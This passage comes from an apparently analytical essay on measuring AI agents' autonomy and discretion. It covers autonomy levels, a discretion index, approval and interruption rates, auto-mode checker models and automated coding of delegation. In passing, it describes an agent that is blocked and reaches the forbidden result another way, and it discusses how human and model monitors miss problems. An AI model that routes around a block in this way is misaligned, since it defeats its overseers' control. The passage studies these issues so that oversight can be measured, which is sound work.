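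In September 2026 Anthropic used this scale in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude models then investigated how people did each kind of work and rated AI's role in it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the collaborating level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

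Converting a ranked scale into the percentage of work above a certain step makes change over time easier to track, but the result depends heavily on which step is the cutoff. If much of the work was just short of "leads" in February, a modest change in habits could have produced a large part of the rise. The percentage also measures the work Claude did rather than the authority anyone formally granted it.

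METR, an independent research organisation, separately spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR concluded human researchers remain in control. This fits the absence of any work at level 5, but it is weak evidence for the 26 per cent because people could be in control at any lower level. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these metrics, which would be a useful check because its own models did the rating.

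### What the scores refer to

| Measure | What it scores | Type of scale | Evidence | Does the content of a decision count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' levels | An agent, as designed and in a given setting | Five ranked steps | How the user takes part in test tasks | No |
| Anthropic's research measure | Work done at one company | Ranked steps, reported as shares | Internal records rated by models | Only through the list of tasks |
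| *The Delegation Divide* | An occupational task | Four ranked steps | Ratings of what agents could feasibly do | Partly |
| Discretion index | A grant of authority | Continuous, from 0 to 1 | The text and settings of the configuration | Only in deciding whether a provision delegates |

*The Delegation Divide* partly accounts for a task's content because its raters record barriers as well as the level, including whether the law requires a human to sign. Its results also suggest that coders can assign levels consistently when each level has a fixed definition. Two models agreed at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A human who rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers agreed with their consensus at 0.85. This form of the statistic penalises near misses only lightly. Nobody has published a comparable figure for coding delegation in AI configurations,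 where the coder must also divide the text into provisions.

Autonomy levels are ranked, but the gaps between them may not be equal. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 may not be the same size as the step from Level 1 to Level 2, so an average level has no clear meaning. If an agent spends 10 hours at Level 1 and 30 hours at Level 4, a report can state that it spent 75 per cent of its time at Level 4, but not usefully that its average level was 3.25.

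Researchers can average the discretion index and use it in regressions, as Epstein and O'Halloran do, but it can look more exact than it is. An agent that scores 0.40 doesn't necessarily have twice the freedom of one that scores 0.20, because the score depends on equal weights that nobody has shown to be right.

### Two refund agents at the same level

Suppose two shops each have a refund agent that needs a manager's approval for any refund above $100 and otherwise works alone. Both are at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The first agent also sets the refund policy, deciding how long customers have to claim and when the shop refunds delivery charges. The second only applies the shop's rules, such as the rule that customers must return anything worth more than $50.

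Both configurations are variations on the 20 provisions scored earlier, with the same five kinds of constraint. The first shop has turned two of its rules into decisions for the agent, so 10 provisions delegate. The second has replaced five decisions about refunds with fixed rules. Only three provisions still delegate, and they concern the order of requests, the wording of replies and when to involve a colleague. The scores are

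$$d_1 = \frac{10}{20}\left(1-\frac{5}{14}\right) = 0.32 \qquad\qquad d_2 = \frac{3}{20}\left(1-\frac{5}{14}\right) = 0.10$$

The autonomy level doesn't show that the first shop's agent could extend the claim period from 60 days to a year without asking anyone, since the approval rule covers only individual refunds. That decision might cost the shop more than any refund the manager reviews.

The index scores the two agents differently only because they make different numbers of decisions. If the second shop added 14 provisions delegating trivial details, 17 of its 34 provisions would delegate and its agent would also score 0.32. A coder who uses no weights should therefore publish the list of delegated decisions beside the score.

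Levels reflect a change in the approval rule better than the index does. The original refund agent scored 0.26. Suppose its shop replaces the manager's approval with the rule "Your authority to pay refunds ends on 31 December." The agent still has five kinds of constraint and still scores 0.26, even though it can now pay refunds without approval until that date. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it would move towards Level 5 but not reach it, because it can still pass conversations to a colleague.

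### An agent that changes level during the day

A product's level of autonomy isn't fixed if its users can change the settings. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which users gave the coding agent more autonomy as they came to trust it. The level therefore applies to a configuration at a particular time, and a researcher who assigns one to Claude Code has to specify the settings.

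Consider a developer whose coding agent must ask her before every change. Her instruction file has ten provisions, five of which delegate, and three kinds of constraint apply besides her approval. With four kinds in all, the discretion index is

$$0.50 \times \left(1-\frac{4}{14}\right) = 0.36$$

After lunch she switches to a setting like Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model checks the riskier actions in her place. She no longer checks every step, and her role is now close to the user's role at Level 4.

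The index moves in the opposite direction. The second model's check counts as "executive action required", and her approval still counts as "legislative action required" because the software can fall back on it. With five kinds of constraint, the score drops to 0.32, so the agent appears to have less discretion just as it starts to do most of its work alone. A coder who also recorded the level of autonomy would notice the contradiction.

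### Certificates and rules

Levels are easy to explain. A manager can understand "the agent acts alone but asks before anything consequential" without learning what a provision is, and someone drafting a rule can attach duties to each level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying organisations' in-house agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' scale and requires stricter controls at higher levels. It cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent for basing regulation on such a scale.

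Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would test the agent privately and certify the maximum level at which it may operate. The certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate it, and the developer would then have to renew it.

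Some changes in discretion would require a new certificate, but the new certificate might not show them. If a shop rewrote its agent's prompt to let the agent set refund policy, the shop would have to renew the certificate, but both the old and new ones could show Level 4.

The proposed test also mixes autonomy with capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate. The evaluator first runs the agent without help and assigns Level 5 if it completes enough of the tasks. If it fails, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. A weak agent will need more help and so receive a lower level. The unreliable shopkeeping agent described at the start, whose owner gave it a payment card and no approval steps, would probably be assigned Level 1 or 2. A certifier who looked only at that result would miss that the agent was already spending money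 without having to get approval.

They suggest the test because capability benchmarks alone can't show how an agent involves its user, and neither can inspecting its code. A certifier could reduce the problem by first checking the approval settings and then separately recording the level at which the agent works well. A large gap between the settings and that level would be a warning to the owner.

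Levels of autonomy also rank an agent lower if it needs approval, even when that approval isn't meaningful. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money once its user clicks to approve. It may be about as risky as an agent one level higher that needs no approval.

### Choosing between them

A level is often enough for one agent doing low-stakes work, or for a rule that has to apply to thousands of different products. Coding every configuration would take a lot of work, and the owner may only need to know when to be available.

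An index is more useful for comparing grants of authority within the same level. A bank with 40 agents at Level 4 can't tell from their levels which one has the most decisions to make, but it could compare their index scores. It could also score successive versions of one agent's configuration to see whether delegated decisions accumulate while the level stays the same.

The index is also easier to correct. If researchers later decide that a list of constraints was wrong, they can recode the saved configurations. They can revise an autonomy level only if someone recorded what the user did, so a certificate that shows only the number 4 is not enough.

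Autonomy levels and discretion indices should be used together where an agent can affect many people or spend a lot of money. A regulator could use levels to choose which agents to examine, provided it also examined low-level agents with powerful tools. It could then require the index and the list of delegated decisions for those agents. For the first refund agent, that list would draw the regulator's attention to the claim period, and the regulator could ask the shop to extend its approval rule to policy changes.

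## Approvals, interruptions and reversals as evidence of discretion

Extending the refund agent's approval rule to policy changes would restrain the agent only if the manager sometimes refused. An agent's logs can show how often people approve, interrupt or undo what it does. These records are evidence of the discretion the agent exercises, which a score based on its configuration can't measure. The rates are easy to misread because each has a different denominator.

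| Measure | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Review share | Decisions that a human examined | All the agent's decisions |
| Approval rate | Requests for permission that a human granted | All requests for permission |
| Interruption rate | Turns in which a human stopped the agent midway | All turns |
| Reversal rate | Decisions that a human undid or changed afterwards | All decisions, or only the reviewed ones |

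A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping. An override rate adds up refusals, interruptions and reversals, so researchers first have to convert them to the same unit.

We can't learn anything from reversal rates about actions that nobody can undo. An agent that only sends emails would have a reversal rate of zero, no matter how bad the emails were.

### A thousand refund decisions

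Suppose a shop has two branches, and the refund agent in each makes 1,000 decisions a month. The downtown manager reviews all 1,000 and reverses 20. The airport manager reviews 100 and reverses 10.

| | Downtown | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| Review share | 100% | 10% |
| Reversals as a share of reviewed decisions | 2% | 10% |
| Reversals as a share of all decisions | 2% | 1% |
| Decisions that nobody saw | 0 | 900 |

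The airport manager looks five times as strict as her colleague when reversals are measured as a share of reviewed decisions, but half as strict when they are measured as a share of all decisions. Neither comparison shows that her agent made 900 decisions without review, so anyone who reports a reversal rate should also report the share of decisions that were reviewed.

The estimate of how many of the other 900 she would have reversed depends on how she chose the 100. If she chose at random, the best estimate is 90, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 160. If she picked the largest refunds or the ones that looked odd, the rest may contain far fewer mistakes. The log should therefore record why she reviewed each case.

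The downtown figures are ambiguous for a different reason. The log would be the same whether the manager read every case or clicked through them. If she read them, the agent exercised almost no discretion, but if she clicked through, it effectively made most of the 980 decisions that stood.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) applied several of these measures to real use. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and it analysed samples of about 500,000 sessions, 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on its models, but it could not reliably link these calls into sessions. Claude models classified the data because privacy limits kept staff from inspecting it.

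At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users catch as many problems as they would by carefully approving each action. In later data from Anthropic, each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, so interrupting 9 per cent of turns would mean stopping the agent about once every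 110 actions.

Counting every interruption as an override would exaggerate how often people overruled the agent, because many interruptions weren't corrections. People interrupted to give missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they had already received enough help in 7 per cent.

The rise with experience may also partly reflect which users become experienced. These comparisons cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before publication averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic adds that some of the shift may come from users changing a default they never liked, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

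Claude Code also stopped itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it sought approval or confirmation. These stops return decisions to the user, but a count of human interventions would miss them. However, Claude Code chose when to ask, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

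A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of tool calls by the customers' agents, with 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because manual checks showed that the classifying model sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. A human can also count as "involved" by sending a message, without reviewing the action.

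About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible. Some of these may have been simulated, since Anthropic couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests. It also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. Agents that make long chains of calls count for more in this sample. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, and all of them used one company's models.

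Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring exercised discretion than approval counts do. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These shares depend on how finely the model divides the work into decisions, and they reflect who appeared to decide, which may differ from who had the most influence.

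### Approving out of habit

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Both figures are Anthropic's own, published without the number of prompts or the period covered, so the difference is weak evidence that users became more lenient.

The approval rate is calculated only from the prompts that users see. According to the August article, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, so the agent in those sessions can have very wide discretion without affecting the rate.

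Sandboxing can also lower a user's approval rate without her becoming any stricter, because it removes prompts she would have approved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts and refuses 30, an approval rate of 97 per cent. If a sandbox removes 840 of the prompts she would have approved, she still refuses 30 of the remaining 160, and her approval rate falls to 81 per cent.

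Many approvals are probably careless. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

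Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help much if it leaves out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action being approved. For example, a manager asked to approve a $90 refund can't tell that it is the customer's sixth this week unless the prompt includes the customer's earlier refunds.

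Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

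The testers were working in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, so they may have cared less about damage than developers working on their own projects would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why it had made the automated check the default. The decline within sessions is still hard to dismiss, because low stakes alone wouldn't obviously make people perform worse over time.

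Adding approval prompts can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs down. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this in a model of a reviewer who tires, but it did not study human reviewers. For example, a manager who sees only the ten riskiest refunds of the day may catch more mistakes than one who has to approve every refund.

### When a model approves a model

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, unless users had already set another default. On 22 October it announced that, the following week, auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. The Claude Code documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions, whatever the plan.

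Other companies have made similar changes. Cursor, another coding tool, now uses an automated check by default for new users (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). OpenAI's Codex can also hand final approval to a separate reviewing agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*).

Cursor reports that its check blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. The 4 per cent isn't comparable with the 3 per cent of prompts that Claude Code users refuse, because Cursor's check reviews only the small share of actions that allowlists and sandboxing haven't already covered. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the check misses.

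Few of an agent's actions may reach the user. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which allowlists and a sandbox cover 800. The checking model reviews the other 200 and, at Cursor's rate, blocks 8. The agent finds another way forward in 6 of these cases and asks the user about the other 2. Because the user decides only 2 of the 1,000 actions, her approval rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and none of these would be informative.

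The agent has less discretion when another model can stop it than when nothing checks it. But exercised discretion covers any choice that no human decides, so the agent and that model together have more discretion than the agent had when a person read every prompt.

Auto mode also moves some of the discretion to the developer, because Anthropic writes the fixed instructions for judging what a user has authorised. The user still chooses the task and the mode. Suppose she writes "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of changes to the code), and the agent tries to overwrite the project's history. With a manual prompt, she would decide whether her request covered that. In auto mode, a model decides by applying Anthropic's instructions, so changing those instructions could affect the same decision for every user.

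Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the checking model so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. In March the checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was reviewing another's work. Two models from the same developer might misread an instruction in the same way, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

Anthropic argues that auto mode is safer in practice than manual approval. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users weren't assigned to the modes at random, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so manual sessions may have involved more work in which serious harm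 was possible.

Another problem with counting blocks is that a blocked agent usually tries something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports the same behaviour after people refuse permission. If the refund agent is blocked from paying $150 in one transaction and pays $75 twice instead, the log contains one refusal, but the customer still gets the money. Before counting a block as an override, a researcher should therefore check whether the agent reached the forbidden result another way.

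### Why rare intervention is ambiguous

Weingast and Moran pointed out that the rarity of Congress's interventions is consistent with both perfect control of agencies and no control at all. Epstein and O'Halloran call this observational equivalence, meaning that two opposite explanations predict the same observations.

An approval rate of 97 per cent is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may rarely propose anything its users would object to, or the users may not be reading the approval prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

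Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to refuse. They reject commands less often, which suggests that they may not check them carefully. But this isn't proof, because a plan involves many questions of preference that a command to list some files does not.

The analogy with Congress is weaker on where the control comes from. An agency behaves because it expects Congress to react, whereas a model may behave because its developer trained it to do what most users want, whether or not the user is watching. The user would rarely intervene and would get good results, but she would be relying more on the developer's control than on her own.

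Congress can also rely on others to monitor agencies. Epstein and O'Halloran describe Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz's distinction between "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves, and "fire alarms", in which they wait for affected groups to complain. In the refund shop, customers raise a fire alarm when the agent wrongly refuses them, but those who are refunded too much are unlikely to write in. A manager who relied on complaints would therefore correct wrongful refusals but miss most excessive refunds.

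### Telling control from neglect

A random audit is the simplest test. Someone other than the downtown manager could pick 100 of the 980 decisions she let stand at random and examine them carefully. If that person found no mistakes, the share of mistakes among all 980 would probably be below 3 per cent, or fewer than 30 decisions. At the airport branch, auditing the unseen decisions would replace a guess about them with an estimate.

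Planted errors test the reviewer. The shop could slip false claims into the downtown manager's queue, with the payments disabled, and count how many she catches. Dividing her 20 real reversals by that share gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes the agent made:

| Share of planted errors caught | Estimated mistakes by the agent | Estimated mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 2 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
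| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 147 | 127 |

Twenty reversals could come from a reliable agent with a careful manager or a poor agent with a careless one. The calculation assumes that all 20 reversals were justified and that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the calculation will overestimate how well the manager catches errors.

The time spent on each review is easy to record, and a very short time can rule out real scrutiny. If reading a complaint and looking at the photographs takes at least 30 seconds, a manager who approved 1,000 cases in 50 minutes, an average of three seconds each, can't have read most of them. Long reviews are less informative, since she may have left the screen open while she did something else. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* sensibly measured the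 overreach people blocked as well as the time they spent intervening.

Success rates can also help show whether people intervene less because they've stopped paying attention. From August to December 2025, human interventions in Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people hadn't merely stopped paying attention, but Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and better models could have improved the results even if supervision got worse.

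None of these tests works well for choices with more than one acceptable answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 analysts worked with an AI coding agent on a study that required four such choices. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured each time, and the agent argued honestly for that option. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

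The analysts went against the agent in 14 per cent of these choices, which might look like healthy independence in an ordinary log. Because the agent's preference was random, the experiment shows how much of the analysts' agreement that preference caused. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, adds that analysts who had already stated a view changed it in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed, but only 6 per cent when it agreed. More than half of participants later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

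The effect may not be the same size in ordinary use. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news article, reports that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could plausibly have been due to chance.

A shop could run the same kind of experiment on complaints where either a full or a partial refund would be reasonable. The agent would recommend one at random, and the manager would decide. Its influence is

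$$I = P(\text{full refund} \mid \text{agent recommends full}) - P(\text{full refund} \mid \text{agent recommends partial})$$

$I$ is 0 if the manager ignores the recommendation and 1 if the manager always follows it. The corresponding figure for the analysts' four choices was 0.72. A high value would show that the agent was largely setting the shop's refund policy. It would not show that the manager was making mistakes, because both refunds were acceptable.

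## Coding agent instructions by machine

A shop can run that experiment on its own agent, but a researcher comparing thousands of agents has to code their configurations, which is slow by hand. At ten minutes each, coding the 888,000 skill files that Lee and colleagues studied would take one person about 74 years of full-time work. Political scientists face a similar problem with laws, and they have tried several ways of using software to find the provisions that delegate authority and constrain its use.

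### Training software on hand-coded laws

Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019), in *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, trained software to imitate Franchino's coding of European laws. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning*, they split 158 laws into 8,417 provisions and labelled each by hand for delegation and for the kinds of constraint it contained. About 15 per cent of the provisions delegated authority to member states and 6 per cent to the European Commission. Both shares are lower than Franchino's because he counted whole articles, which they divided further.

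The software turned each provision into a list of its words and two-word phrases, then dropped the rare ones, leaving 1,278 of 79,088 terms. For each label it built many decision trees, which sort provisions by a series of tests, such as whether the term "member state" appears. Together the trees give a probability, and a provision counts as delegating if that probability is above 50 per cent.

Anastasopoulos and Bertelli then ran the software on all EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017 and calculated a discretion index for each. They report that software trained on only a tenth of the hand-coded provisions reproduced an important finding of the original study.

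Some kinds of constraint were too rare for the software to learn, so Anastasopoulos and Bertelli trained only eight classifiers (programs that each detect one kind) for national authorities and eight for the Commission. They still divided the number of kinds found by twelve, so the constraint ratio can't exceed 8/12 and every law keeps at least a third of its delegation ratio. They argue that the missing kinds are too rare to matter much. This seems fair for European law, where only one of the 8,417 provisions required member states to hold public hearings.

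### Why accuracy is misleading

Accuracy is the share of all provisions that the software labels correctly. Most provisions contain no constraint of any given kind, so software can be very accurate without finding any. Two other measures avoid this problem. Precision is the share of the provisions flagged by the software that really contain the constraint. Recall is the share of the real cases that the software flags. The F1 score combines them:

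$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Anastasopoulos and Bertelli also tested simpler models for comparison, and these failed in different ways. All the results in this table are for constraints on the Commission.

| Constraint | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting requirements | Support vector machine | 0.995 | Undefined | 0 |
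| Public hearings | Support vector machine | 0.997 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Time limits | Support vector machine | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Consultation requirements | Naive Bayes | 0.027 | 0.017 | 1.00 |

The first model never flagged a reporting requirement, so its precision was undefined, but it still classified 99.5 per cent of provisions correctly. Naive Bayes found every consultation requirement by flagging nearly every provision. The time-limit model had the highest accuracy, although half of the provisions it flagged were wrong and it missed half of the real time limits. These figures are consistent with a test set containing only two real time limits. In that case, finding one more would have raised the model's recall from 0.50 to 1.

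The main classifiers did better, with F1 scores for delegation of 0.75 for the Commission and 0.73 for member states. Constraints were harder to classify. Franchino and colleagues (2023) found that only five of the 16 constraint classifiers performed well, which they defined as an F1 score above 0.5. Of the rest, three were middling at best and eight were poor.

Franchino and colleagues attribute many of the failures to wording. A provision that lets another body overrule a decision can look much like one that requires its approval, so the software confuses the two. Rulemaking requirements, by contrast, are worded differently depending on the subject of the law. Word lists also don't record who has to do what. One article of a regulation has the Commission decide after consulting a member state's authority, and has member states act after consulting the Commission. The two sentences use mostly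 the same words but constrain different bodies.

Classifiers can sometimes detect rare provisions well. Only 22 provisions required the Commission to hold public hearings, but the classifier for hearings found every real case, and about seven in ten of its flags were right. Legislators use much the same phrase for hearings every time. An index of AI agents might therefore detect spending caps quite well, since most contain a sum of money, but miss procedures that every developer words differently.

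### Parsing sentences

Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, used grammar to work out who must do what. A parser, a program that identifies the grammatical role of each word, finds the subject, the main verb and any modal verb such as "shall" or "may". A set of rules then classifies the sentence. "The governor shall act" is a delegation, "the governor shall not act" is a constraint and "the governor may act" is a permission. A fourth category, entitlement, covers sentences such as "the governor retains the power to act".

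They compared the counts from these rules with Franchino's hand coding of more than 150 European laws. The parser's counts explained 44 per cent of the variation in hand-coded delegations but only 6 per cent of the variation in constraints. The parser found about twice as many delegations as the human coders, probably because the coders treated related statements as one. In a separate test on American state laws, the parser matched the researchers' blind coding of delegations over 80 per cent of the time.

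The rules define delegation more loosely than Epstein and O'Halloran do. "The secretary shall raise benefits by 11 per cent" would count as a delegation because it gives an official a task, even though it leaves the official nothing to decide. The rules put permissions, which more plainly offer a choice, in a separate category.

The results still match theory on average. After American states introduced merit systems, which made civil servants more independent of politicians, their laws contained about 15 per cent more provisions. Legislatures also delegated more to governors of their own party. Errors can average out over fifty states and many decades, but not for a single law or agent.

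Franchino and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2023. They parsed each sentence, then used two trained models to recognise institutions and types of verb. For example, one model labels "Central liaison office" as a national authority, and the other labels "inform" and "consult" as information verbs. They then applied rules to the result, under which "The Commission shall inform the member states" is a constraint, while "the Commission shall apply" followed by a measure confers a power.

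This table compares the number of constraints each method found per law with the number people found. The figure for Vannoni and colleagues is the square root of the 6 per cent above.

| Method | Laws in the test | Correlation with hand coding |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers trained on word lists (Anastasopoulos and Bertelli) | Major EU laws, 1985–2016 | 0.47 for national authorities, 0.30 for the Commission |
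| Parsing rules (Vannoni and colleagues) | Franchino's older set | 0.24 |
| Parsing with trained recognition (Franchino and colleagues) | Major EU laws, 1985–2016 | 0.64 for national authorities, 0.47 for the Commission |

Even the best of these correlations is moderate, and the length of the laws probably raises it, since both people and software find more constraints in a long law. The combined method also finds too many constraints, especially on member states. Human coders count "member states shall" as a constraint only when detailed rules follow, and no general rule of grammar captures that distinction.

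Some of the disagreement may come from the human coders. Vannoni and colleagues suggest that their poor result for constraints may reflect how subjective the original coding was.

### Language models as coders

In a 2026 follow-up, Franchino and colleagues report that their extraction rules did very well when checked against human coding and outperformed transformer models, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Their 600,000 sentences came from European laws, which use regular grammar and fixed terms, so a more flexible method had less to add.

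Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025), in *Delegation Across Democracies*, trained LegalBERT, a small language model for legal text, to find delegating provisions. They tested it on landmark American laws and report high accuracy. In a law with the average delegation ratio of 28 per cent, a model that labelled every provision as non-delegating would be 72 per cent accurate, so precision and recall would be more informative here too.

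The best figures come from *Toward Automatic Delegation Extraction in Japanese Law* (Fujita, Sawada and colleagues, 2026), which used 69,730 sentences that a legal publisher had annotated by hand. Its best model had an F1 score of 0.95 at finding the words that signal delegation, such as "Cabinet Order". Larger Llama models scored 0.94.

This task is much easier than coding discretion. The models looked for fairly standard expressions, in provisions chosen because they contained one. The American requirement to use the "best available control technology" delegates a great deal without any such expression. Fujita and colleagues' second task, finding the lower-level provision that the expression refers to, needed more interpretation, and the models did worse at it. One model put the right provision among its first ten suggestions over 90 per cent of the time, but first in only 51 to 56 per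 cent of cases at the finest level of detail. Fujita and colleagues recommend the system as an aid to human annotators, who would choose from the list.

Agent instructions are less regular than laws, so language models should code them better than grammar rules do. Vannoni and colleagues warn that their rules would not work well on non-legal language, and the refund agent's configuration supports the warning. None of its 20 provisions contains "shall", "must", "will", "may" or "can". "Decide whether a complaint justifies a refund" and "Close the request once the refund has gone through" are both plain commands, although only the first leaves the agent a decision. The rules would find no delegations to the agent and no constraints on it, so its score would be 0 instead of 0.26.

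Language models can read such commands, but there is little evidence that they code them reliably. Zarzycki's human reviewer chose the same broad subject as the models at most half the time, and subject is probably easier to judge than discretion.

### The Agentic Adoption Index

Lee and colleagues do not label provisions. They wanted to know which occupations' work people have built into agents, as opposed to work that AI could do or that people have tried in a chatbot. They started with 3.8 million skill files collected from public GitHub projects in July 2026. They removed files that they couldn't retrieve, that had no instructions, or whose descriptions were very short or not in English. They then used a language model to remove skills unrelated to work and dropped duplicates, which left 887,568 skills.

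Each skill has a short description and a longer body of instructions. Lee and colleagues used software to convert the description into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for 17,951 tasks in the O\*NET database. The similarity between a task and a skill is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The Agentic Adoption Index for occupation $j$ is

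$$\text{AAI}_j = \sum_{t} w_{jt} \times \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \text{sim}(t,s)$$

where $w_{jt}$ is the importance of task $t$ in the occupation, with the weights adding up to 1, and $S$ is the set of skills. In other words, the index averages each task's similarity to every skill, then averages the tasks.

Computer programmers score highest among 748 occupations, at 0.191, and management analysts are third, at 0.185. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons score lowest, at 0.041. The index correlates at 0.56 with a measure of AI capability, at 0.47 with a measure of what available tools can speed up, and at only 0.26 with people's use of Claude. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that writing a skill takes effort, so people do it only where the technology works reliably.

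They also compared the index with a well-known 2017 estimate of which jobs computers would take over. The overlap between the high-risk jobs and the high-scoring ones, measured as the number of jobs in both groups divided by the number in either, was 0.33. If each group contains half of all occupations, chance alone would produce the same overlap, so the old estimate seems to be of almost no use in predicting where people now build agents.

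The index rises with pay among occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that need a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that the best-paid professionals either can't specify their work in advance or choose not to. Physical work may partly explain the fall, since dentists, dermatologists and podiatrists are among the 20 lowest scorers. The regressions control for what AI tools can speed up, which should account for some of the effect of physical work, but perhaps not all of it.

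The results were similar with 53,000 skills from a separate marketplace, but the formula has a weakness that this check can't detect. Averaging over every skill gives an occupation a higher score for resembling the whole collection, even if few people have built anything for it. Suppose 1,000 skills matched an occupation's tasks perfectly, with a similarity of 1, and all the others had a similarity of 0.05. The occupation would score 0.051, compared with 0.050 without those matches.

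The index may be a good measure of adoption, but it can't measure discretion because it excludes the body of each file, which contains the instructions that grant or limit authority.

### Inspecting an agent's code

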